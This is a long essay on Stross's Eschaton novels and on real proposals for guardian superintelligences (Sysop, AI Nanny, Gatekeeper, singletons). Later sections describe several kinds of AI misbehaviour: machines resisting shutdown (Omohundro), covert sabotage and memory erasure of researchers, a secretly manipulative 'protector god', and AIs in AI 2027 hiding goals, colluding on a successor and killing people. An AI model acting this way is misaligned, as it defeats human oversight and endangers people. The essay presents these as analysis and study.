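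Maria Farrell (2009), in *Why you should read Charles Stross*, drew on her work in internet policy to object to Rachel's speech. She wrote that she had entered the field because she thought this kind of "escapist rhetoric" would hand the internet to big business and repressive governments. She argued that the network was developing into "the ultimate technology of control", though early users had concluded that nobody could control it because it could get round a broken link. She wanted to know how the societies in Stross's fiction got from universal surveillance to the freedom of his later Earth.

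She can't learn this from the novels, and Stross didn't claim that she could. In his reply, he conceded that the panopticon, a prison in which a guard can see every inmate at any time, might be the flip side of the more hopeful stories about the singularity. He doubted that governments could make it work. They were collecting huge amounts of data, he argued, but only people could label it accurately, so governments would need a great many analysts to make sense of it. This argument has dated badly, because software can now read and sort messages in bulk. Farrell's objection also applies to the Festival's gifts. A telephone that connects its owner to the whole galaxy could also report everything its owner says, and only the Festival's indifference protects the people of Rochard's World from this.

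Stross had never believed that technology was enough. When Doctorow asked him in 2003 about the sign on Martin and Rachel's shop, he said that access to tools and ideas was a good start, because without it people can live as serfs and never know that anything better is possible. But he said they also need equality before the law and the freedom to hold unpopular opinions. On a planet of fifty billion people, even a machine that can make anything cannot give everyone a hundred square kilometres of wilderness. He added that some tools do not fit some cultures, and that revolutionary governments often begin with a literacy campaign because people who cannot read cannot take in the new ideas.

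Stross made a similar argument about poor countries in *Response, Part 1* (2009). He wrote that a nation with enough tools and ideas only sometimes works out how to build good institutions, and that too much change too quickly risks revolution or civil war. Rochard's World gets the tools in a week but no new institutions, which may be why so many people go back to the old institutions.

### Telephones for Afghanistan

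In October 2010 David Betz, a senior lecturer in war studies at King's College London, proposed something like the Festival's opening move for Afghanistan. His blog post, *Fresh from the Department of Crazy Ideas: Phonebomb Afghanistan*, suggested giving every Afghan a free mobile phone to weaken the Taliban by creating a space in which ideas could "find their own levels". Betz cited *Singularity Sky* as his model and noted that, in the novel, contact with a more advanced culture devastates the established order of the less advanced one.

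The idea was less eccentric than its title. That year the United States planned to spend about $263 million on communications in Afghanistan, according to Benton's *Mobile Phones Combat Taliban's Afghan 'Information Wastelands'* (2010). Its special envoy, Richard Holbrooke, said that people in areas held by insurgents heard little except militant propaganda. Phones were also already spreading. The United States Institute of Peace's *Can You Help me Now?* (2010) counted 13 million subscriptions among 29 million Afghans, up from almost none a decade earlier, and growing by an estimated 53 per cent a year.

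Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, described how phones make it easier for insurgents to organise attacks, but also easier for the government's side to share information against them. Insurgents seem to have judged the balance differently in Afghanistan, where they attacked the mobile networks, and in Iraq, where they threatened companies that failed to keep the networks running.

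Nobody carried out Betz's plan, so it has had no direct test. But many Afghans got phones anyway. The phones may have helped people exchange ideas, but they did not stop the Taliban from taking Kabul and the rest of the country in August 2021.

Four years later, in mid-September 2025, the Taliban banned fibre-optic internet in the northern province of Balkh to "prevent immorality", as IODA's *Taliban Expands Moral Crackdown In Afghanistan* (2025) recorded, and then extended the ban to other provinces. Dawn's *Taliban internet cut sparks Afghanistan telecoms blackout* (2025) traced the order to the supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada. The United Nations' *Out of reach* (2025) says that the authorities in some provinces later restored the connection only for certain users, including government offices, banks and consulates. The New Republic's rulers make much the same exception for themselves.

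At five in the afternoon on 29 September, the authorities shut down the fibre network across Afghanistan. Mobile service failed too, and for 48 hours Afghans could not go online, or call or text by mobile phone. Hasrat-Nazimi and Sirat (2025), in *Taliban's internet shutdown in Afghanistan*, reported experts' warnings about damage to trade and to the education of girls, who relied on online lessons and whom the Taliban had already barred from secondary schools. Businesses, banks, markets and airports closed, according to CADE's *Internet restored in Afghanistan after 48-hour shutdown* (2025). An official had said that the cut would last "until further notice", but service returned on 1 October. The government explained neither the shutdown nor its end.

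The Taliban could cut off the whole country's phones in an afternoon because nearly all of them depended on one fibre network, which the Taliban controlled. The Festival's telephones connect to machines in orbit, where the New Republic cannot reach them. Satellite internet is the closest real equivalent, but somebody has to smuggle in the equipment and pay for the service. The shutdown lasted only two days, most likely because of the harm it did. Like the New Republic, the Taliban need some of the technology they distrust, since their own offices, banks and airports run on it. A government in that position has a strong reason to keep the network running and control what people do on it, as Farrell feared. China has filtered its internet this way for more than two decades without giving up online trade.

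## What does Iron Sunrise show about the Eschaton's limits?

In *Singularity Sky*, the Eschaton achieves its aim through one engineer and a sixteen-microsecond error. In *Iron Sunrise*, it does not stop someone from blowing up a star and killing a planet's population, apparently by violating causality. Human characters have to find the culprits and save a second planet from the consequences.

### The explosion and the fleet

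Moscow's star was a yellow star like the Sun. A single star normally has to be at least eight times as heavy as the Sun to become a supernova. Late in its life, such a star builds up a core of iron, which cannot release energy by fusing further, so the core collapses and the outer layers fly off. The Sun will never get hot enough to make iron. The novel's title suggests that the weapon gave Moscow's star an iron core that it could not have formed naturally.

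Fourmilab's *Books by Stross, Charles* puts the blast at a hundredth of the energy of a supernova, enough to kill everyone on Moscow at once and destroy the planet within an hour. The figures are plausible. Excluding neutrinos, a supernova releases about 10<sup>44</sup> joules, so this blast would release 10<sup>42</sup>. A planet of the Earth's size and distance from its star would intercept about 4.5 × 10<sup>32</sup> joules, roughly twice the energy needed to pull the Earth apart against its own gravity. Wednesday's space station was 3.6 light years away, so its residents had more than three years to leave before the radiation arrived.

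Reviewers differ slightly on whether the weapon broke the edict. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Iron Sunrise* calls it a causality violation that the Eschaton failed to stop. Fourmilab says only that whoever used it quite likely relied on technology that risked the Eschaton's punishment.

Accounts also differ on whether Moscow's survivors ordered the attack on New Dresden or the planet's defences launched it automatically. Either way, the ships left without proof of who had destroyed the star. New Dresden was the obvious suspect because of its trade dispute with Moscow, though that had never turned violent. The Soviet Union built a similar retaliatory system, called Perimeter, in the 1980s. If nuclear explosions had wiped out the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could have launched the remaining missiles. Moscow's fleet had to pick its target from hundreds of inhabited worlds, far more than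 the few possible attackers Perimeter's designers had to consider.

According to Publishers Weekly, the counterstrike travels at 80 per cent of the speed of light. At that speed, each kilogram of a warship carries as much energy as 14 megatons of TNT, or about a thousand Hiroshima bombs. The ships are thirty-five years, or 28 light years, from New Dresden. Evacuating all eight hundred million inhabitants in that time would require moving about 63,000 people off the planet every day.

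### The recall codes and the murders

Two of Moscow's ambassadors can call off the attack, but three others can overrule them with a "coercion code". The name suggests that the code is meant to stop an enemy from kidnapping two ambassadors and forcing them to issue the recall.

This arrangement protects against kidnapping but makes murder very effective. A killer who wants New Dresden destroyed doesn't need to learn a code or capture anyone. If six ambassadors survived the explosion, killing five would make the attack impossible to call off. With only two left, either could condemn eight hundred million people by refusing to cooperate.

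The murders are also evidence in New Dresden's favour, because its people need the ambassadors alive more than anyone else does. According to Publishers Weekly, the United Nations already knows that somebody set New Dresden up. But the ships are still coming, so Rachel has to keep at least two ambassadors alive and persuade them to act.

In the novels, a causal channel can send the code quickly. According to Fourmilab, the channel uses entangled particles to carry messages instantly over any distance, as long as somebody has first delivered the particles by slower-than-light travel. A slower-than-light warship could carry them from home. Real entangled particles are linked, but they can't carry messages because each measurement gives a random result.

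Instant messages to such fast ships raise the same problem as the *Heron* and the *Swift*. Suppose a warship is ten light years from an ambassador, moving away at 80 per cent of light speed, and answers the recall code instantly by its own clocks. The answer would reach the ambassador eight years before he sent the code, and before Moscow's star exploded. He could then warn the planet, which would violate the edict. So either Moscow's diplomats had a time machine without knowing it, or the channels follow some fixed standard of time, like the preferred frame described earlier.

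### What Wednesday knows

According to the publisher's description on Goodreads, Wednesday is the only person who knows who destroyed Moscow, but she "has no idea what she knows". She came across the evidence on her last errand for Herman. If she had not gone, it would probably have stayed on the abandoned station.

The killers who later murder her family reveal its importance and give her a reason to find out what it was. She and her companions travel on the liner *Romanov* with agents of the ReMastered, who hijack the ship. One of the villains then explains the scheme to the captive heroes, in a scene that reminded Bureau 42's reviewer of the spy parody *Austin Powers*.

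TV Tropes calls the ending bittersweet because disaster is averted, but with losses. The ReMastered are defeated partly because Franz, one of their own, turns against his commander, Portia. The Eschaton contributes only Herman's advice and Wednesday's errand, and the people at the scene do everything else.

### The ReMastered and their unborn god

In the 2003 discussion that Lebkowsky introduced, Stross said the sequel would move from the conservatives of the New Republic to Nietzschean "space nazi types". The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche imagined a higher kind of human, the *Übermensch*, and the Nazis later misused the idea to support their racial doctrine. Stross made the parallel obvious in the villains' titles. As elfs noted, the chief villain calls herself an "ubermadchen", and her superior's title is overdepartmentsecretary.

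When the ReMastered kill people, they perform a kind of last rites, with prayers and a machine that records the victim's mind for the unborn god. Fourmilab compares them to followers of the physicist Frank Tipler. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler argued that intelligent life would fill the universe and control its final collapse, which would allow it to compute without limit. Life could then simulate everyone who had ever lived. Tipler called this final state the Omega Point and identified it with God. Four years later, astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which makes a collapse unlikely.

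Tipler's god would need no records of the dead, because its unlimited computing power would let it simulate every possible human being. The ReMastered have to collect minds one at a time, so they think that murdering someone whose mind they have stored only postpones the rest of that person's life, which a god will restore. A medieval chronicler credited a papal legate with similar reasoning at the siege of Béziers in 1209. When soldiers asked how to tell heretics from good Catholics, the legate reportedly answered "Kill them all", because God would know his own.

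The same belief weakens the Eschaton's main threat. People who expect to return from the dead have less to fear from a rock moving at nearly the speed of light, if they keep copies of the stored minds on another planet.

The ReMastered want their god to replace the Eschaton and know that it will not be safe while the Eschaton exists, so each side has a reason to strike first. The edict's ban on time-loop computers seems designed to prevent this rivalry.

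The ReMastered's unborn god could already be helping its followers, if it ever comes into existence and can send information back in time. The Eschaton says in its edict that it exists in humanity's future, yet it has been acting on humanity for centuries. The destruction of Moscow does not show whether the ReMastered's god has intervened, since human conspirators with the right weapon could have done it alone.

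If there is only one, consistent history, one side has already won, though nobody yet knows which. If people can overwrite history, neither side can be sure its victory will last, because the loser may still find a way to change an earlier event.

### Why didn't the Eschaton save Moscow?

A review in the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society (LFS, 2005) says the Eschaton sometimes seems "powerless or unwilling to interfere." Herman is only a small extension of it and has to act through sympathetic people such as Martin and Wednesday, with all their weaknesses. He trains Wednesday and helps her escape but does not save her family. She begins to doubt that he has her interests at heart.

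Those limits are part of the story. Readers have had to work out the reasons for them, and the table sets out four possibilities.

| Possible explanation | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The Eschaton did not know about the weapon | Herman needs Wednesday to collect evidence afterwards | Herman had been talking to her, on one of Moscow's own stations, since she was a child |
| It knew but could not act | Herman works only through people | The Eschaton has struck planets and blown up stars before |
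| It knew and chose not to act | It has never promised to protect people from one another | The weapon apparently broke the one rule it does enforce |
| A rival hid the weapon or blocked the response | The ReMastered expect a god that might reach into its own past | That god may never exist |

Herman's long friendship with Wednesday is the strongest evidence against the view that the Eschaton was taken by surprise. He might have such friends on thousands of worlds, and one of them happened to live near Moscow. But if he chose her because he expected the explosion, he prepared a witness and allowed the planet to be destroyed.

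The warships approaching New Dresden travel slower than light and break no rule, so the Eschaton has no reason of its own to destroy them, even though they may kill eight hundred million people. Its attitude to Moscow is harder to explain. The Greek philosopher Epicurus is supposed to have asked whether God is willing to prevent evil but not able, or able but not willing, and the LFS reviewer's phrase presents the same choice. The Eschaton never claimed to be a god or to be kind, so its failure to prevent most human suffering is easy to explain. That does not explain a failure to prevent a causality violation, which it forbids for its own protection.

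### Why there is no third book

DD-B (2005) wrote in *Book Note* that *Iron Sunrise* raises a possible threat to the Eschaton and never resolves it.

In *The Library of Dream* (2010), a discussion on the community website MetaFilter, Stross wrote on 23 September that "there'll be no more Eschaton books". A disappointed reader asked him to describe how the story might have continued, as Niven had once done for his own fictional universe in the essay "Down in Flames". Stross replied the next day that he would use a series of blog posts about books he would not write to explain where the setting was broken.

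On 25 September Stross posted *Iron Sunrise Variations*, about the drafts of the second novel, most of which he had heavily revised or cut. In *Space Pirates of KPMG*, posted on 30 September, he wrote that his mistakes in *Iron Sunrise* had left the novels' universe "broken". He also outlined the third book, in which the New Republic's unpaid sailors turn to violent piracy and clash with the established pirates, who prefer to audit a ship's cargo and work with commodity traders to profit from price differences at its destination.

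Stross returned to the subject in 2013 in another post, *Crib Sheet: Iron Sunrise*. An online reading diary, *Charles Stross's Eschaton novels* (2013), recommends the post for explaining that the series stopped because his earlier choices had left him no good way to continue it.

### The trouble with a guardian that can act across time

The plot shows one way Stross wrote himself into a corner, though it may not be the one he had most in mind. If the Eschaton learned that Moscow's star had exploded, it could send a warning to its earlier self a month before the attack. The earlier self could then arrange for the weapon to fail, much as Martin made the New Republic's fleet arrive late, and nobody would know there had been a plot. Any violation that readers see must therefore be one that the Eschaton permitted or could not undo.

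If the Eschaton permitted the attack, Rachel's investigation loses much of its suspense, because the Eschaton could have prevented the attack and may still step in. If it could not undo the attack, the characters' choices matter, but the Eschaton is in far more danger than they realise. Its enemy is most likely another being that can act across time, and one that can defeat it once, at a time and place of its choosing, may be able to do so at the moment of the Eschaton's origin.

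The Eschaton might have a good reason to leave some crimes alone. Each message it sends to its earlier self changes its own history, perhaps in ways it can't predict, so it could decide that losing a planet is less dangerous than rewriting several years. This would keep it powerful and still give people something to do. But a conspirator could then get away with a violation by keeping the damage just below the level at which the Eschaton would risk changing its history.

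A fallible Eschaton would also have trouble telling whether it had already lost. If it was used to receiving messages from its future self and they stopped, the silence might mean that its future self had decided not to interfere, that an enemy was blocking the messages, or that it no longer existed after a certain date.

The American writer Poul Anderson faced the same difficulty in his Time Patrol stories, which began in 1955. His guardians are the Danellians, humanity's superhuman descendants, who live more than a million years in the future and recruit ordinary people to protect the history that leads to them. In "Delenda Est", criminals travel back and help Carthage defeat Rome. The Danellians cannot undo the change because they never come to exist in the altered history. The repair is left to two patrolmen who survived because they were on holiday in the Ice Age, before the change took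 place.

Anderson's solution gives the humans a job that their masters cannot do, and it depends on those masters being far away in time. Stross's Eschaton has been present since the twenty-first century and has an agent talking to a girl on one of Moscow's stations, so distance in time cannot explain its limits.

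## Has anyone seriously proposed a superintelligence like this?

Three proposals come close, though none concerns time travel. In 2001 the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a machine he called the Sysop, and thought a benevolent AI would probably choose to become one. In 2011 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" and concluded that trying to build it was probably a good idea. In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark outlined a "Gatekeeper" as one of twelve possible futures, without recommending it.

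All three machines would have the last word in human affairs, so they would be singletons in Nick Bostrom's sense.

### Is the Eschaton a singleton?

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a single decision-maker at the top with two powers. It can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify.

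One of Bostrom's examples closely resembles the Eschaton. He suggested that people might hardly notice a machine singleton in daily life, because it could act merely as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as basic security. He warned against assuming that every singleton would behave like a large human bureaucracy, which tends to micromanage and expand its powers.

The Eschaton meets Bostrom's test of control, which depends on what a singleton can do, whether or not it does it. The Eschaton has never collected taxes, but it once assigned territory to nine billion people in a day. Its control is weaker in small matters, where it relies on people like Martin.

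It is harder to say whether the Eschaton is the only agency at the top. By Bostrom's definition, a government of Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. The human colonies in the novels don't disqualify the Eschaton, since none of them could defeat it. The Festival might, since neither novel shows who would win a fight between them. But Rachel's duties include watching the Festival for time travel, so people in the novel seem to think the edict applies to it too.

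Bostrom allowed that many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. Time travel makes such separation much harder, because beings far apart in time could still affect each other. If the ReMastered's unborn god ever exists and can act on its own past, the Eschaton has an equal and is not a singleton.

*Iron Sunrise* also casts doubt on the Eschaton's ability to prevent threats. If the Eschaton tried to stop the attack on Moscow and failed, it does not meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton. It looks like a singleton in the first novel but may not be one in the second.

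### Yudkowsky's Sysop

Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI that would remain benevolent while it rewrote itself into a superintelligence. He expected the first such machine to guide humanity through the singularity and then probably become a Sysop, short for "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer. The Sysop would underlie everything in the solar system, much as an operating system underlies the programs on a computer.

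He first considered the alternative, in which each new superintelligence runs a separate community and people join whichever they like. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. Most of the machines might be good, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor and would consume everyone not already protected by another machine. If each new machine had a 1 in 52 chance of being an aggressor, the chance that at least one had appeared would pass 50% with the thirty-sixth machine.

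Perfect defences would create a different problem. The ruler of a closed community could create trillions of conscious minds and torture them, and nobody outside could break in to help. Yudkowsky wanted a single system underneath all the communities to prevent both outcomes.

The Sysop would forbid people to harm or coerce other conscious beings, including any they had created. Otherwise, people could do as they liked with their own property. Yudkowsky gave the example of a man who tries to turn some of his matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house. The attempt would fail, and he would receive an error message. Yudkowsky admitted that this picture was childishly human, but he used it to show that an all-powerful machine need not be meddlesome.

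The Eschaton punishes people for breaking its rule or secretly arranges for them to fail. The Sysop would not need to punish anyone, because it would control matter closely enough to make the forbidden act impossible. To do that, it would have to be present everywhere, including on an Earth set aside for people who wanted to keep living as ordinary humans.

The Sysop would also be more generous than the Eschaton. Yudkowsky imagined that it would offer each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the solar system and the chance to become an uploaded mind. To stop people from copying themselves into poverty, it might require anyone who created a new citizen to give that citizen enough computing power to live on.

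The programmers would give the AI a concern for people's welfare and leave it to decide whether a Sysop was the best way to serve them. If the AI found that nobody can safely hold so much power, or that people's hatred of living under a Sysop outweighed the suffering it prevented, it should set up several independent civilisations instead. In principle, the Sysop's rule could be ended by argument, but only if the AI accepted the argument.

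In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should instead work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and act on that.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel thought that nobody knew how to build the AI Yudkowsky wanted. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a more modest machine to keep the world safe while people learned how. His argument has five premises:

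- Nobody can realistically halt the advance of technology.
- As technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less skill and money.
- People are becoming less able to monitor dangerous technology and stop disasters in time.
- A Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be relied on to bring about a good singularity.
- A permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable.

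The last premise is a value judgement. It explains why Goertzel chose the word "nanny", since a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and control robot factories, self-driving cars and a huge force of robots. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. It would help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods, and block any technology that threatened its work. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary.

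Goertzel developed the idea in a 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people, or AIs of human ability, will have decided against it. Goertzel presented the Nanny as a plausible way this could happen. In this version, its makers could design it either to delay the singularity or to prevent it permanently.

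Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked with Yudkowsky, doubted that the Nanny would be so much easier to build. They argued that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully benevolent AI, according to *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Goertzel's own list of goals supports their argument. The machine would have to predict billions of people's opinions about plans they had never heard of in order to avoid what a strong majority would oppose. It would also need to know which deaths are involuntary.

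Goertzel conceded that nobody could specify these goals perfectly. He wanted the Nanny to stay open to suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals, but admitted that it might misunderstand that instruction too. He thought the main question was whether having a Nanny would be safer than having none.

Goertzel was less convincing about self-preservation. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that machines with almost any goal will seek resources and protect themselves. Goertzel replied that this applies mainly to machines competing with others of similar power, and the Nanny would have no equals. But even a machine without rivals has a reason to avoid being switched off, since a machine meant to protect humanity for 200 years will fail if somebody turns it off after ten.

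Others worried that absolute power would corrupt such a machine. Goertzel answered that Lord Acton's warning about power describes human psychology, not intelligence in general. The same argument came up in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Singletons Rule OK*. One reader preferred a world of competing powers, even with many casualties, because a tyrant would eventually seize control of any singleton. The reply was that "Acton is for humans", though its writer admitted that trusting the people who set up the machine was less simple.

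Goertzel saw two ways to install the Nanny. The most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they do now, or one group could build it and switch it on without asking anybody else. The Eschaton also took power without asking anybody, but no human group seems to have planned it.

### Tegmark's Gatekeeper

The Gatekeeper has far fewer duties. Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, defined it as a superintelligence that interferes as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another one. He credited the idea to his friend and fellow physicist Anthony Aguirre. Tegmark proposed it to protect an imagined society that has abolished property and guarantees everyone an income. People there run their own affairs, but their technology keeps improving and might eventually produce a superintelligence that takes over.

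The Gatekeeper's designers would have to build in its goal so firmly that the goal survived as the machine became superintelligent. The Gatekeeper would then watch for rival projects, using the least intrusive surveillance it could devise. It might begin by spreading ideas that praise human self-determination. If researchers carried on, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work. Tegmark suggested that it could use microscopic machines to erase their progress from their computers and their memories.

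The Eschaton sabotages the New Republic's fleet in much the same way, leaving the navy no obvious sign of interference. The example also shows a difficulty with minimal interference. Erasing a scientist's memories disrupts society almost not at all but disrupts the scientist a great deal, so the designers would have to decide whose disruption counts.

*AI Aftermath Scenarios*, Conn's (2017) summary of Tegmark's scenarios, describes the Gatekeeper's world as one with many cyborgs and robots slightly less intelligent than people, where technological progress has stalled forever. Tegmark noted that the Gatekeeper might trap humanity in the solar system if settling other planetary systems requires a superintelligence. The Eschaton's rule restricts people much less, since the Eschaton itself took them to other stars and lets them travel between them.

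Tegmark's imagined critics also object that the Gatekeeper would not care if people caused terrible suffering or drove themselves extinct. The Eschaton is similarly indifferent to the warships approaching New Dresden. Tegmark also described a "protector god", a machine that would secretly help people while letting them feel in control of their lives. In the 1930s, for example, it might have given Hitler a fatal stroke. But it would have to allow some disasters to avoid being noticed, just as British codebreakers in the Second World War let some convoys sail into danger to hide that they could read German messages. That reason doesn't quite excuse the Eschaton for Moscow, because everybody already knows it exists, though it might still want to hide how much it knows.

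### How close are they to the Eschaton?

| | Eschaton | Sysop | AI Nanny | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Violating causality within its historic light cone | Harming or coercing conscious beings | Technology that threatens its work | Creating another superintelligence |
| What else it does | Very little since it resettled nine billion people | Shares out the solar system and offers uploading | Fights disease, involuntary death and scarcity | Nothing |
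| Who chooses its goal | Apparently the Eschaton itself | Programmers supply benevolence, and the AI decides what follows from it | Its designers | Its designers |
| How it enforces the goal | Warnings, secret agents, destruction of planets and stars | It makes forbidden acts impossible | Surveillance and robots | Persuasion, distraction, sabotage |
| How it could end | A rival or a change to the past might remove it | The AI could decide that nobody needs it | It hands over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Its design includes no end |

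The Gatekeeper is the closest match. It has one narrow purpose, prefers quiet sabotage and otherwise leaves people alone. It would also permanently prevent a rival from emerging, which may be what the Eschaton is trying to do by banning time-loop computers.

But the Gatekeeper forbids creating a superintelligence by any method, while the Eschaton forbids only time travel. Someone who built a superintelligence with ordinary computers would break the Gatekeeper's rule but not the Eschaton's. The Gatekeeper's rule therefore has fewer loopholes, but it is harder to apply, because the Gatekeeper has to decide when a clever program becomes a superintelligence and watch every laboratory that might produce one.

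Under the proposals, people would also have more say at the start than they do in the novels, where nobody got to debate the Eschaton. Tegmark expected a public controversy over whether to build a Gatekeeper, and Goertzel hoped that governments would agree on a Nanny.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some technologies may be so dangerous that civilisation cannot survive them unless somebody reliably prevents their use. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one by luck rather than care, and people cannot uninvent a technology.

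Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bombs turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In that case, Szilard could hardly persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and each person he told might reveal the secret. Governments could close physics departments and confiscate glass, but somebody would eventually rediscover the method, and people would start destroying cities.

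The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

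A small minority is enough to cause this if destruction is easy. If one person in a million would use such a bomb, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people.

Bostrom also described dangers that don't depend on madmen. A weapon might give such an advantage to whichever country strikes first that even peaceful governments feel they must use it. Millions of people might each do a little harm that adds up to a catastrophe, as would happen if greenhouse gases warmed the Earth several times more strongly than they do. Or an invention might have a hidden danger. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues had to calculate whether it would.

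Causality violation could be a black ball in several of these ways. The New Republic's admirals have an ordinary military reason to use time travel, not a wish to destroy civilisation, and any navy that expects its enemy to use it has a reason to do so first. The ReMastered are closer to Bostrom's destructive minority, since they expect their god to restore the people they kill. A crew that went back to change one battle might also alter far more of history than it intended.

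The main difference is that Bostrom was concerned with the civilisation that invents the technology, whereas the edict protects the Eschaton's own history. These interests partly coincide if people can overwrite history, since the colonies would vanish along with the Eschaton. But many violations would not reach back anywhere near the Eschaton's origin. If an admiral sent himself a message from next week, the greatest danger to his neighbours would probably be the Eschaton's response. In such minor cases, the punishment turns a technology that would have done limited harm (a grey ball) into one that destroys the civilisation using it (a black ball).

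Bostrom considered four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He saw limited promise in restricting technology or changing what people want, so he concentrated on the other two, policing within states and governance between them. For policing, he imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would monitor the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He calculated that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

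The Eschaton provides global governance on one subject and relies on a few agents for policing, which is risky by Bostrom's standards. He argued that deterrence is inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies, even if every offender is certain to be caught, because some people don't care about being caught, so somebody has to stop them beforehand. The Eschaton has the same problem with the ReMastered, and it has no network of tags to warn it.

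Bostrom claimed only that it would be unreasonable to feel sure the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He gave no overall verdict on surveillance or world government, and he warned that a world government could become a single point of failure if people with a harmful ideology took control of it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complained that critics often miss these limits. The commenter read Bostrom as calling mass surveillance necessary only if the world faced something like a technology that let one person start a pandemic and kill billions. This is broadly right, but Bostrom added that in some cases the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention, so people would have to accept it without knowing whether they needed it.

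### Should people or a machine keep watch?

More recent writers have mostly wanted humans to do the Gatekeeper's job. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that the first group to control a powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single task that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. His example, which he did not mean as an actual plan, was destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. Such an AI would do the Gatekeeper's job once instead of permanently. The same year, the mathematician Andrew Critch objected that a company planning to disable its competitors by force would make them hostile and speed up the race.

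By 2025 Yudkowsky no longer believed anyone could build a safe guardian soon. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argued that developers grow modern AI systems through training and cannot reliably choose the goals those systems will have. They called for an international ban on superintelligence. If they are right, a guardian would be no safer than the machines it is supposed to prevent, because its makers could not be sure of giving it even one simple goal.

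Aguirre, who suggested the Gatekeeper to Tegmark, also favoured a ban enforced by humans in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He proposed legal limits on how much computing power anyone may use to train or run an AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in the same month, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expected rival states to restrain each other. A country that tried to dominate the world with AI would risk sabotage by the others, from cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. This resembles the Eschaton's combination of sabotage and threats, except that several governments would use them against each other.

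The best argument for a machine guardian is that human bans may not last. Goertzel predicted that if the United States stopped developing dangerous technologies, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than an example. Tegmark thought that only a global totalitarian state could make people give up technology on a broad scale, because any country that refused would gradually grow rich and strong enough to take over. A ban on advanced AI is narrower than a ban on technology in general, and it is easier to enforce while the necessary chips come from a few factories. Enforcement will become harder if researchers learn to do the same work with fewer or older chips. A superintelligent guardian could improve its methods as the people it was watching improved theirs.

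*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, shows how such a guardian might go wrong. In one of its two endings, the United States and China let their AIs jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, to keep the peace between them. People welcome it, but both older AIs have secretly acquired goals of their own and design Consensus-1 to serve them. It later kills almost everyone. The story is fiction too, but it illustrates a danger that the Gatekeeper's makers would have to rule out, which is that a machine can enforce its public rule perfectly for years while pursuing something else.

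### Have the novels influenced thinking about AI?

There are few documented uses of the Eschaton in writing about AI, and its similarities to these proposals don't prove that one inspired another.

Stross did not take the Eschaton from Yudkowsky or Bostrom, because he had finished a draft of *Singularity Sky* by 1998. Yudkowsky described the Sysop in 2001, two years before the novel came out, and Bostrom traced his definition of a singleton to informal remarks he had published in 2002. Stross and Yudkowsky both wrote to the Extropians' mailing list, where people often discussed godlike machines, and they may have drawn on the same conversations.

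Goertzel and Tegmark wrote after the novels and could have read them, but they mention other influences instead. Tegmark credited Aguirre with the Gatekeeper, and the society it protects comes from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003). Yudkowsky had compared his Sysop with the communities of uploaded minds in Greg Egan's *Diaspora*.

In the LessWrong discussion *Accelerando as a slow reasonably nice takeoff story*, one participant treated another of Stross's books, *Accelerando*, as a model of how a singularity might unfold. In that book, people upload their minds first, and superintelligence arrives only after machines have begun to turn the inner planets into a vast swarm of computers. The participant contrasted this with Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*. *Accelerando* suits such a discussion better than the Eschaton novels, which begin long after their superintelligence has appeared and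 give little detail about how it developed.

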